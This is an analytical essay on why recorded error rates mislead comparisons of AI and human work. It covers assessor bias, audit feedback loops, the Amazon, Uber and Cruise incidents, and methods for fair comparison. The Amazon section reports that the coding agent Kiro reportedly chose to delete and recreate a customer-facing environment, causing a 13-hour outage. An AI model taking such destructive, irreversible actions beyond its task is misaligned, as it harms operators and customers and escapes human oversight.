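People may react more to how obvious an error is than to who made it. In Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman's *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, participants avoided algorithms more after blatant mistakes than after mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. In the two experiments that compared algorithms with people, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made one. A direct replication of an influential study of algorithm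 aversion suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to that study's result too. An AI whose rare errors are absurd could therefore lose people's trust faster than a person whose more frequent errors look reasonable, even if people judge both by the same standard.

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 participants sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. The track records were the same whether they were attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or dice. Participants then decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The difference between a good record and a poor one affected their confidence most for human forecasters, less for AI and least for dice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally punish machines more for the same failures. However, participants saw only the words "success" and "failure",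 so the experiment could not capture the effect of an error that looks stupid.

Across many studies, the average aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. They argue that this resistance depends on the context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task, such as forecasting a product's sales, did not need a personal touch. Both analyses cover attitudes to AI in general, so they can't show how heavily people weigh a particular error.

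People may also demand more of machines when the stakes are higher. *When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants became less willing to use an algorithm for an especially important decision, although it was recognisably better than a human expert. Such caution can be reasonable, since a software fault may recur in every copy, but it compounds any distortion in the records. Suppose someone will accept a machine only if its recorded error rate is half the human one, and the records include twice as large a share of the machine's errors as of human errors. The machine's true error rate would then have to be a quarter of the human rate.

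How people judge AI also depends on whether they have human failings in mind. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in hiring. Those who considered human recruiters first had fewer concerns about AI, while those who considered AI first became more critical of humans. If human errors are missing from the record, people may have less reason to compare AI with humans.

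### What assessors' knowledge does in medical trials

In medical research, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared ratings by assessors who knew which treatment patients had received with ratings by blinded assessors. According to *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*, the unblinded assessors overrated patients who had received the treatment under test.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, reports how much unblinded assessment distorts outcomes that require judgement. For yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessment multiplied the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in the two groups, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). A treatment that did nothing would appear to reduce the odds of a bad outcome by 36%. Unblinded assessors also exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations for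 outcomes scored on a scale, and by 27% for the time until an event.

If assessors of clinical notes were equally biased, an error rate of 20% in blinded ratings would become about 14% for an author they favoured and 28% for one they were biased against. Without blinding, two equally good writers could appear to differ by several percentage points even if assessors read every note.

The evidence from trials varies, however. When the systematic review pooled studies with a mix of objective and subjective outcomes, unblinded assessment made almost no difference (a ratio of 1.01). *The impact of blinding on trial results* reports moderate confidence in the bias when blinded and unblinded assessors work within the same trial, but low confidence when the comparison is across trials. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that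 a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes in either direction and by an unpredictable amount.

Recorded harms are the closest medical counterpart to recorded errors, and they seem to be less affected by whether assessors know which treatment a patient received. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* analysed 858 trials and found no difference in estimated harm between trials with blinded and unblinded assessors (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.07), even for subjective harms. But in trials that did not blind patients or care providers, the estimated odds of harm were about a third lower. Patients and care providers are often the first to notice a problem and decide whether to mention it, so blinding only the people who classify reports may come too late to prevent unequal recording.

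### When a label raises or lowers scrutiny

Reviewers who do not use AI themselves seem more suspicious of it. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and only 0.02 among those who had. Almost all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code, which may explain why the label did not affect them. But the suspicion may not disappear entirely as AI spreads. In thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, participants trusted people less if they disclosed using AI, and this effect was weaker but still present among participants who liked technology.

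Studies conflict on whether people are more suspicious of AI that works independently. In an older study by Huang and colleagues, also described by Butler and colleagues, software engineers rejected more code changes when these were labelled as the work of a machine acting alone. But managers in Wiles and colleagues' subgroup checked an AI employee's work less well than an AI tool's. Wiles suggests that managers assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. An employer's apparent endorsement might therefore make people complacent rather than suspicious, although no experiment here varied the endorsement. Rejecting more machine-labelled changes would raise the capture rate only if the extra changes rejected were faulty.

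Programmers may be less critical when the AI is helping them than when they review its finished work. Saarland University (2025) reports that programmers working with an AI assistant were more likely to accept suggestions without evaluating them critically than programmers working in human pairs. This may not contradict the surveyed developers who said they scrutinised AI code more strictly, because accepting help with one's own task is different from approving someone else's change. The assistant's suggestions may also have differed from a human partner's.

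Reviewers can miss more errors when changes are hard to check, even if the label has no effect. In the experiment with 385 participants, reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, and the results did not show that this depended on whether the label named a person or an AI. If developers give AI larger or more complicated changes than they give people, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the AI's errors even if they treat its work the same way. Of the 158 respondents to *Plausible Is Not Enough* who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 27% mentioned the size or volume of the changes.

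## How do unequal records distort deployment and oversight decisions?

Unequal records can lead an organisation to choose the worse performer, check the wrong work and leave common faults unrepaired. In the first section's example, people got 400 of 10,000 tasks wrong and the AI got 200 wrong, but the record held 56 human errors and 190 AI errors. A manager who trusted that record would keep the people and accept 200 extra errors. Unequal records can also favour a worse AI. If an AI got 8% of tasks wrong but only 5% of its errors were recorded, its recorded error rate would be 0.4%, below the people's 0.56%. A manager who switched to that AI would double the true number of errors.

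Unequal recording does not always change the decision, but it is most likely to when the true error rates are close. An AI that got only 0.4% of tasks wrong would have a recorded error rate of 0.38% if 95% of its errors were recorded. It would still look better than the people, even with only 14% of their errors recorded.

### Four decisions and the mistakes that follow

The table shows the wrong choice that each kind of distortion encourages.

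| Decision | AI errors over-recorded relative to human ones | AI errors under-recorded relative to human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to deploy or withdraw an AI | Rejecting or withdrawing an AI that errs less than the people who do the work instead | Deploying or keeping an AI that errs more |
| What to automate | Leaving people to do tasks that the AI would do better | Automating tasks that people do better |
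| Where to place reviewers | Checking AI work closely while worse human work goes through | Trusting AI work while reviewers recheck people |
| What to repair | Fixing minor AI faults while common human errors continue | Retraining staff while the same fault recurs in every copy of the AI |

A company may find it harder to discover that it was wrong to withdraw an AI than that it was wrong to deploy one. Somebody may eventually notice the errors of an AI in use, but a withdrawn AI produces no new evidence that it should have been kept.

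Managers who decide what to automate also compare tasks with each other, and records of human errors can mislead them before any AI is involved. In the Sydney hospitals, for example, none of the errors that observers saw nurses make when giving medicines had an incident report. Managers who used incident reports to choose which tasks to automate would see no reason to start with giving medicines.

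### Amazon's outages and two accounts of their cause

In mid-December 2025, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

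Amazon blamed the outage on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It called AI's involvement a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. Amazon's explanation may be accurate even if the agent did delete it, since an agent can take a destructive step that correctly set permissions would have blocked. But if an organisation records such an outage under only one cause, it counts towards either the human or the AI error total, not both.

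Amazon's retail website then had several outages in early March 2026. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. It lost another 6.3 million in an outage on 5 March. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's report on internal documents, attributes the first incident partly to Q, another of Amazon's AI tools, and the second to a change released without the formal documentation and approval process.

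Before a meeting about the outages, Amazon circulated a briefing note. It described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting, citing the Financial Times, which had seen both versions.

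Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in the one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The note and the reply contradict each other less than they seem to. The note covered several months, while Amazon's reply covered outages within about a week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", because it can include changes that an engineer typed by hand on an AI's advice. Outsiders cannot tell whether the person who deleted the reference was correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassing fact.

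The total number of these events would depend on which public source was used to count them. The OECD's incident monitor has an AI-generated entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), which attributes outages in both the shop and AWS to AI-assisted code and leaves out Amazon's denial. A count based on Amazon's statements would include two incidents that involved AI tools, the December outage and one of the March outages, and none that AI caused.

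AI-linked outages also attract more publicity. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, notes that an ordinary AWS outage gets a terse status notice and perhaps a summary, whereas Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks after reports linked outages to AI. Quinn reads the rebuttals as defensive, but Amazon was answering prominent news stories that it considered false, and newspapers are less likely to run such stories about ordinary human mistakes.

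### The figures needed to judge a sign-off rule

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no such rule. Internal documents do describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, with stricter review and more paperwork (Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). NDTV reports that two people review each change, and it mentions no exemption for code written without AI.

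A list of AI-linked incidents alone could not have justified the narrower rule, whether or not that rule existed. Managers would also have needed to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and how many of each caused an incident. The figures in this table are invented.

| | AI-assisted changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes released | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Serious incidents caused | 12 | 6 |
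| Incidents per 1,000 changes | 1.5 | 3.0 |

AI features in two thirds of these incidents, yet an AI-assisted change is half as likely to cause one as a change made without AI. The example is plausible. Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If engineers use AI for most of their work, AI will feature in most incidents even if it adds no risk.

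If senior engineers caught half of the dangerous changes in each group, they would have to review about 1,330 AI-assisted changes to prevent one incident, but only about 670 unassisted changes. Their time would be better spent on the unassisted changes, unless the average AI-linked incident did more than twice as much damage. Amazon's managers would therefore also have needed to know how much damage each incident did. Amazon lost about 50 times as many orders in the 5 March outage as in the one linked to Q. If NDTV's account and Amazon's are both right, a rule covering only AI-assisted changes would not have applied to the 5 March outage.

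The figures would have to come from similar systems and engineers of similar seniority. If junior engineers' unassisted changes failed as often as their AI-assisted ones, the rule should have covered both. Investigators would also have to ask about AI use after every incident and record whether anyone had reviewed the change beforehand. Otherwise, a failure caused by a lack of review could be blamed on the AI.

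Amazon has said that it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data for an independent analysis. Its statement is reassuring only if it counted incidents from changes made both with and without AI. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites some outside evidence against AI. The code-review company CodeRabbit studied 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code. However, issues found in review are not outages, so the study cannot show which changes at Amazon most needed a second reader.

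Industry surveys leave the same gap. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging software. In it, 81% said their companies had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The article gives no matching figure for changes made without AI. Even very reliable tools could produce such a result at large companies. If each company released 5,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and one in 3,000 caused an incident, 81% of companies would have at least one incident.

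### The Uber and Cruise withdrawals

Two withdrawals of self-driving cars each followed a single crash, and neither decision was based on a crash rate that could be compared with that of human drivers. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its tests. In May it permanently ended testing in Arizona and planned to resume in other cities with fewer cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that Uber made that decision before federal investigators published their preliminary findings.

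In the same year, 36,560 people died on American roads, about 100 a day, and most of those deaths can be linked to human error, according to Senate testimony by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). People drove vastly more miles than Uber's test fleet, and the fleet's one death is too few for a reliable rate, so comparing the death counts does not show that Uber's test cars faced a harsher standard than human drivers.

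Stopping the tests was also defensible without any rate, because the crash exposed specific hazards. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Volvo's emergency braking system was switched off in automated mode. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The investigators named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Recording the death only as a human error or only as an AI error would omit some of the problems that needed fixing.

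The Cruise case involved an incomplete account of what the car had done. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car also hit the pedestrian, then pulled forward and dragged them about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

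Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm found that staff had meant to show officials the full video but never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself" (Fortune (2024)). Connection problems repeatedly froze the video. The firm did not conclude that Cruise had misled regulators on purpose (Michigan Public (2024)). Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors.

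An official who did not know about the dragging would have had a record of the human driver's error but not of the robotaxi's worst one, and might have let an unsafe car stay on the road. Once the omission came out, the regulator had reason to doubt Cruise's other reports, so a low crash rate calculated from them was unlikely to restore its confidence. Under-recording favoured the AI at first but later helped bring about its withdrawal.

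### When checks go where errors were found before

Decisions about oversight also shape later records, because reviewers find errors only in the work they check. Suppose an AI and a group of people do equal amounts of work and both get 5% of it wrong. A company audits 100 pieces of work, 70 by the AI and 30 by the people, and the auditors spot every error. On average, they will find 3.5 errors in the AI's work and 1.5 in the people's. A manager who looks only at the totals will think the AI makes mistakes more than twice as often.

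If the manager divides the next 100 audits in proportion to the errors found, the AI gets 70% of them again, because on average 3.5 of the 5 errors found are the AI's. Repeating this process will, on average, preserve the original split without testing whether it is justified. The manager can't detect the problem from the total number of errors found either, because at equal error rates 100 audits find five errors on average however the manager divides them.

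Sending every later audit to whichever side has more recorded errors is worse. The second round will find an average of five errors in the AI's work and none in the people's, bringing the totals to 8.5 and 1.5. After a third round they will be 13.5 and 1.5. The people's error rate could then double without anyone noticing. This method can also pick the wrong side from the start. If the people get 8% of their work wrong, the first 30 audits of it will find 2.4 errors on average, still fewer than the AI's 3.5, so all later audits will go to the AI even though it is more accurate.

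Chance can have the same effect under the proportional rule. At a 5% error rate, 30 audits of the people's work have a 21% chance of finding no errors. If that happens and the auditors find any errors in the AI's work, the people will get no audits in any later round.

The proportional rule also exaggerates real differences. Suppose the AI gets 5% of its work wrong and the people get 4% wrong, and the audits start evenly split. In expectation, each round multiplies the ratio of AI audits to human audits by 1.25. After ten rounds, the AI gets about 90% of the audits, although it makes 56% of the errors.

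*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models software that sends officers where it forecasts the most crime and then learns from the crime they find there. The model is an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, someone draws a ball and puts it back, and police patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If they find a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes future patrols there more likely.

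If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, each one's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting mix and early luck. If one has even a slightly higher rate, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Reports from residents weaken this feedback loop but do not remove it. By the same reasoning, customer complaints would reduce the effect of lopsided audits but might not correct it.

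The researchers' correction gives less weight to crimes found in places that the police visit often. When police find a crime in one neighbourhood, the new ball goes into the urn only with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's current share of patrols. In the audit example, each error found in the AI's work would count with a probability of 30% and each one in the people's work with a probability of 70%:

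AI: 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05

People: 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05

The two sides now add equally to the evidence, so the split of audits drifts towards 50–50. If the true error rates differed, the audits would settle in proportion to those rates instead of going almost entirely to one side. Dividing the errors found by the number of audits removes the same distortion from the comparison, since 3.5 errors in 70 audits and 1.5 in 30 are both 5%. Neither calculation works for a side that gets no audits, and neither corrects for auditors missing a larger share of one side's errors.

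### Should AI get more scrutiny at equal error rates?

Equal error rates do not make the risks of AI and human work equal, and there are reasons to deliberately check AI work more closely. By contrast, Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by Tech Brew (2026), says "the bar for AI code is the human error rate". On that view, an AI that errs as often as people needs no more checking than they do.

A single AI can repeat an error everywhere it is used. Suppose 100 offices each employ a clerk who has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. About five offices will get it wrong, and it is extremely unlikely that all 100 will. If they all use the same AI, with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 95% chance that no office will get it wrong and a 5% chance that every office will. The expected number of mistakes is five in both cases, but 100 simultaneous failures can do more than 20 times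 the harm of five, because there may be no unaffected office to take over. Mueller similarly argues that cloud companies' errors and security weaknesses could spread more widely if the companies all used the same AI coding platform.

A shared fault is also easier to find and fix, because one audit can uncover the misreading for every office, while the clerks' mistakes would need separate audits. The danger of repetition is therefore a strong reason to test a system on many kinds of cases before release and introduce it in stages, but a weaker reason to read more of its output indefinitely. Human errors can also share a cause. The outdated wiki that misled Amazon's AI tool could have misled any engineer who read it.

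Novelty is a more straightforward reason to scrutinize AI more closely. Suppose auditors find 500 errors in 10,000 human tasks and five errors in the first 100 tasks by a new AI. Both rates are 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4% for the human rate and from about 1.6% to 11.3% for the AI's. More audits of the AI will therefore reveal more about which is better than more audits of humans. The extra scrutiny should shrink as evidence accumulates, unless the system or its task changes substantially. Employers do much the same when they supervise new staff closely for the first few months.

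Accountability is harder to settle when an AI makes the mistake. A manager can ask a person to explain a mistake and can retrain or discipline them. After an AI's mistake, the user, the employer and the developer may blame one another. Quinn accuses Amazon of cutting staff, pushing the rest to use AI and then blaming them for not supervising it properly. Amazon said an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That is a legitimate finding about the outage, but it doesn't settle who should answer for what an agent does with permissions that someone gave it by mistake.

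Adding a reviewer alone does not resolve that question, and may only provide another person to blame. Naming someone in advance who can stop the system and must answer for its results would help more. The reviewer also has to be able to do the job. Uber's operator was there to catch the automation's errors, but investigators described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

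Some AI work may also need more checking because it currently gets too little. TechTarget reports that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning tools, 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Raising those checks to the standard for human code would treat the two equally. It would still help to know how often developers check their own code or a colleague's, which may be less often than they should.

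On balance, closer scrutiny makes most sense for new systems and for errors that could spread widely before anyone noticed. A company can justify it without believing that the AI makes more errors than people do, but managers may later treat the extra errors found this way as proof that it does. People may also lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing either make a mistake, which would make that misreading more damaging.

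### Recorded errors can be repaired

A full record may make an AI look bad, but it also helps engineers find errors to fix. Suppose the company in the first section's example repairs the causes of half the recorded errors, and each repair prevents one error in the next 10,000 tasks. The AI's true errors fall from 200 to 105, while the people's fall only from 400 to 372 because most of their errors were never recorded. The people made twice as many errors as the AI before the repairs and make about 3.5 times as many after them. A repair to shared software can also prevent the same error in every copy, although it may introduce new faults.

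Detailed records let investigators of the Uber crash reconstruct how the system had classified Herzberg from one moment to the next. The operator said they had been attending to the car's control display just before the crash, but the display's data showed no interaction at that time, and records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on the operator's phone throughout the trip. Without these records, investigators would have had much less evidence about the software's part in the crash, and perhaps only the operator's word about the human part. Uber later kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, which NTSB said reduced the risk of testing.

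Recording an error does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. American hospitals made no improvements after most of the recorded harm events that inspectors could follow up. Amazon, however, made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the December outage. That safeguard should catch some human mistakes as well as AI ones, so the response to a visible AI failure can also reduce human error.

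If the capture rates stayed the same after the repairs in the example, the next record would still show more AI errors than human ones, about 100 to 52. A manager who judged both sides by those totals would penalise the AI even though it had improved more, and its operator would have a reason to log fewer errors.

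## How can a fair comparison be designed?

In the fairest comparison, people and an AI do equivalent tasks, and assessors search both sets of results equally hard for errors without knowing who produced which. The comparison then doesn't depend on which errors staff or software happened to record. If existing records are the only evidence, an analyst can estimate what share of each side's errors was recorded and correct for it, but a mistake in those estimates can reverse the ranking. In the first section's example, the people are worse than the AI if 14% of their errors were recorded, and better if 35% were.

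### Equivalent tasks

Giving every task to both the people and the AI ensures that neither gets the easier cases. The organiser draws the tasks from ordinary work, gives both the same information, and keeps each from seeing the other's answers. This design suits work that both can do separately, such as writing up a recorded consultation or reading a scan.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used this design. Human experts and several AI models from 2025 appraised the same research papers on microbes and cancer, and part of the task was to find errors in the statistics or the presentation of results. The human evaluator found four errors. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of these, and each found one, a miscalculated percentage. But GPT-5 also found three errors that the evaluator missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro found two,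 and GPT-5 Nano found one.

Scoring GPT-5 against the evaluator's list would have counted one success, three misses and three false alarms, even though all three alarms were correct. Organisers should therefore combine both sides' findings in one list and have assessors judge every item.

A person and an AI can't both take the same phone call or drive the same trip. For such work, the organiser can assign each task at random to a person or the AI as it arrives. Each task should then count towards whichever was assigned it, even if a person takes over from the AI halfway. Otherwise the AI could hand its hardest cases to people, and any errors in those cases would count as human errors.

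Random assignment balances task difficulty only on average, so a fair comparison needs many tasks. If people get 4% of tasks wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong, a test with about 1,140 tasks per side has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That assumes the assessors find every error. If they find half the errors on each side, the test needs about 2,310 tasks per side to have the same chance.

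Random assignment also does not correct for unequal recording. If the organiser assigned the tasks at random but counted errors from ordinary records, the AI would still appear to get 1.9% wrong and the people 0.56%.

### Random audits

A random audit looks for errors afresh instead of relying on the ordinary record. The auditors list all tasks completed by the AI and by humans, including those that prompted no complaint or alarm. They draw a random sample from each group and examine each sampled task from the beginning. Each group's error rate is the number of tasks with errors divided by the number examined.

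*Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* describes an audit of this kind at a Swedish university hospital. Two teams, each with a nurse and two physicians, used different methods to search the records of 350 randomly selected orthopaedic admissions from 2009. Together they found 160 adverse events in 105 of the records (30%).

Many audits check only work that has already been flagged. *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* covers 56 studies that checked hospitals' administrative data against patients' charts. In 24 of them, the researchers selected charts that a screening programme had flagged as containing an adverse event. Such a check can find false reports but not missed events. Another 11 studies included both flagged and unflagged charts, and 21 used a random sample of unflagged ones.

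Auditing unflagged work also lets evaluators estimate the capture rate. In the first section's example, the people have 56 recorded errors, all genuine, in 10,000 tasks. Suppose auditors examine 500 of the other 9,944 tasks and find errors in 17 (3.4%). That implies about 338 unrecorded errors and 394 errors in total, so the estimated capture rate is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 21%.

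Auditors don't need to check AI and human work at the same rate if they divide the number of errors found by the number of items checked. Equal rates are still a sensible precaution, because someone may later compare the error totals. An audit of finished work will still miss errors that left no trace in it.

### Blinded assessors and one written standard

To blind the assessors, the organiser puts human and AI work into the same layout, removes names and other clues to its source, and mixes the items in random order. Assessors then apply one written standard that defines an error, sets grades of severity and gives borderline examples. Two assessors should judge each item separately. At the end, the organiser can ask them to guess whether a human or an AI produced each item. If they are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

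The comparison of eleven AI scribes with clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration used blinded raters and one scoring scale. Together, these prevent raters from applying a stricter threshold to one side's errors and from being more suspicious or lenient because of an AI or human label.

Irrelevant details can influence assessors even when they have a written standard. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model judge from companies' descriptions whether automated-vehicle crashes were serious enough to report to the police. The instructions told the model to disregard certain details, which Jang then edited to see whether the answer changed. Renaming the company changed the answer in 14% of cases, and adding that the automated car was towed changed it in 15%. Some of these changes may be random variation in the model's answers, but removing the company's name beforehand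 would have prevented any effect of the name.

Even then, an account written by one party can influence an assessor. Data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. Using the companies' descriptions, the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of these, although it was instructed to judge by the contact alone. Assessors should therefore see video, sensor data or the original work wherever possible.

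AI assessors need blinding too. In the study of research papers on microbes and cancer, GPT-5 scored answers from several models, including its own, without being told which model had written them. But hiding the names would not help if GPT-5 preferred text in its own style. A fairer panel would include human assessors or other companies' models.

Blinding also doesn't make assessors equally good at finding inventions and omissions, so the organiser should give separate results for each kind of error.

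### Outcomes that enter the record whoever caused them

Some outcomes are recorded regardless of who was responsible. Deaths are the clearest example. Falls can be another, since hospital bills revealed some that nursing homes had left out of their own reports. The organiser of a comparison can use such an outcome by choosing it before seeing the results, checking how it is recorded for the AI and for humans, and counting it from the same source for both if possible.

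For driving, *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing crashes in which an airbag deployed or speed changed by at least a set amount. Neither criterion requires judging whether a driver would have called the police.

Whether a car was towed after a crash looks like an objective outcome, but it can depend on who was driving. Jang found 791 crashes in the federal reports in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the automated car was often standing still when another vehicle hit it. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home.

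When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a severe crash, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of the automated cars' severe crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crash by an automated car qualified as severe.

Serious outcomes are also rare, and they may not reveal much about minor errors because the two can have different causes. Scanlon and colleagues give this reason for not assuming that a reduction in minor crashes implies an equal reduction in severe ones. Much office work has no suitable outcome at all. A refund, for example, appears in the accounts whether a person or a chatbot made the mistake, but only if the customer noticed and complained.

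### The same instruments for people

An organisation can also record people's work as fully as it records the AI's and apply the same rules for detecting errors to both. It might fit human-driven cars with the same crash sensors as self-driving cars, save programmers' edits and test runs, or record phone calls. This captures errors that people would otherwise correct or forget without reporting. The University of Michigan's study of instrumented ride-hail cars used this method and found far more crashes than police records suggest.

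Even when all work is recorded, someone still has to find the errors, and people may work differently when they know a camera is on. Those who volunteer for recording may also be more careful than those who refuse.

Continuous recording intrudes considerably on workers' privacy. It picks up breaks, private conversations and information about customers or patients, and an employer could use it for discipline. Fear of discipline may also make workers hide mistakes, so the recordings would miss some of the errors they are meant to capture. To reduce these problems, an employer could record only a random sample of shifts and give the recordings to outside researchers, who would report only totals and delete the recordings after counting the errors.

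Recording less about people may be enough. A crash recorder, for example, reveals much less about a driver than continuous video. Scanlon and colleagues note that recorders meeting the American federal standard must trigger when a collision changes a car's speed by 5 mph. These recorders can miss lighter bumps, so a fair comparison would have to exclude the automated cars' lighter bumps too. If a random audit of finished work is enough for the comparison, there is little reason to record people at all.

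### Correcting for missed errors and false reports

When nobody has run such a test, an analyst has to work from the recorded rates. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave a correction. It follows from the formula for a recorded rate:

recorded rate = true rate × capture rate + (1 − true rate) × false-report rate

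Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

recorded rate = true rate × (capture rate − false-report rate) + false-report rate

Subtracting the false-report rate from both sides and dividing gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-report rate) ÷ (capture rate − false-report rate)

Suppose both sides in the example have a false-report rate of 1%, so that the recorded rates are 2.88% for the AI and 1.52% for the people. The corrected rates are

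AI: (2.88 − 1) ÷ (95 − 1) = 2%

People: (1.52 − 1) ÷ (14 − 1) = 4%

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend applying the correction to each group separately, with that group's own capture and false-report rates, unless the rates are the same across groups. Separate rates are essential when comparing AI with people. If an analyst used the same two rates for both, and the capture rate was higher than the false-report rate, the side with the lower recorded error rate would always have the lower corrected rate too.

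When the capture rate is low, small mistakes in the assumed rates can change the result a lot. If the analyst put the false-report rate at 1.2% instead of 1%, the AI's estimate would fall from 2% to 1.8%, but the people's would fall from 4% to 2.5%. At 1.6%, the people's estimate would be negative, which is impossible, so the analyst would at least know that the assumed rates don't fit the record. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that when the denominator is small, the correction becomes unstable and confidence intervals can widen sharply.

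An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on one case. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false-positive rate used in the correction came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been about 5.7%.

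Analysts often know the share of recorded errors that are genuine instead of the false-report rate. They can then use an equivalent formula:

true rate = recorded rate × share of entries that are genuine ÷ capture rate

If the AI's recorded error rate is 2.88% and 66% of the entries are genuine errors, the corrected rate is again about 2%. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured the share of genuine errors for an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers, by checking all 316 possible mistakes the tool had flagged in a random sample of 60 papers with at least one flag. A small check leaves a lot of uncertainty. In one sample from the audit of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues, a clinician confirmed 20 of 21 errors, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of genuine errors ran from 77% to 99%. A corrected error rate would be more than a quarter higher at the top of that range than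 at the bottom.

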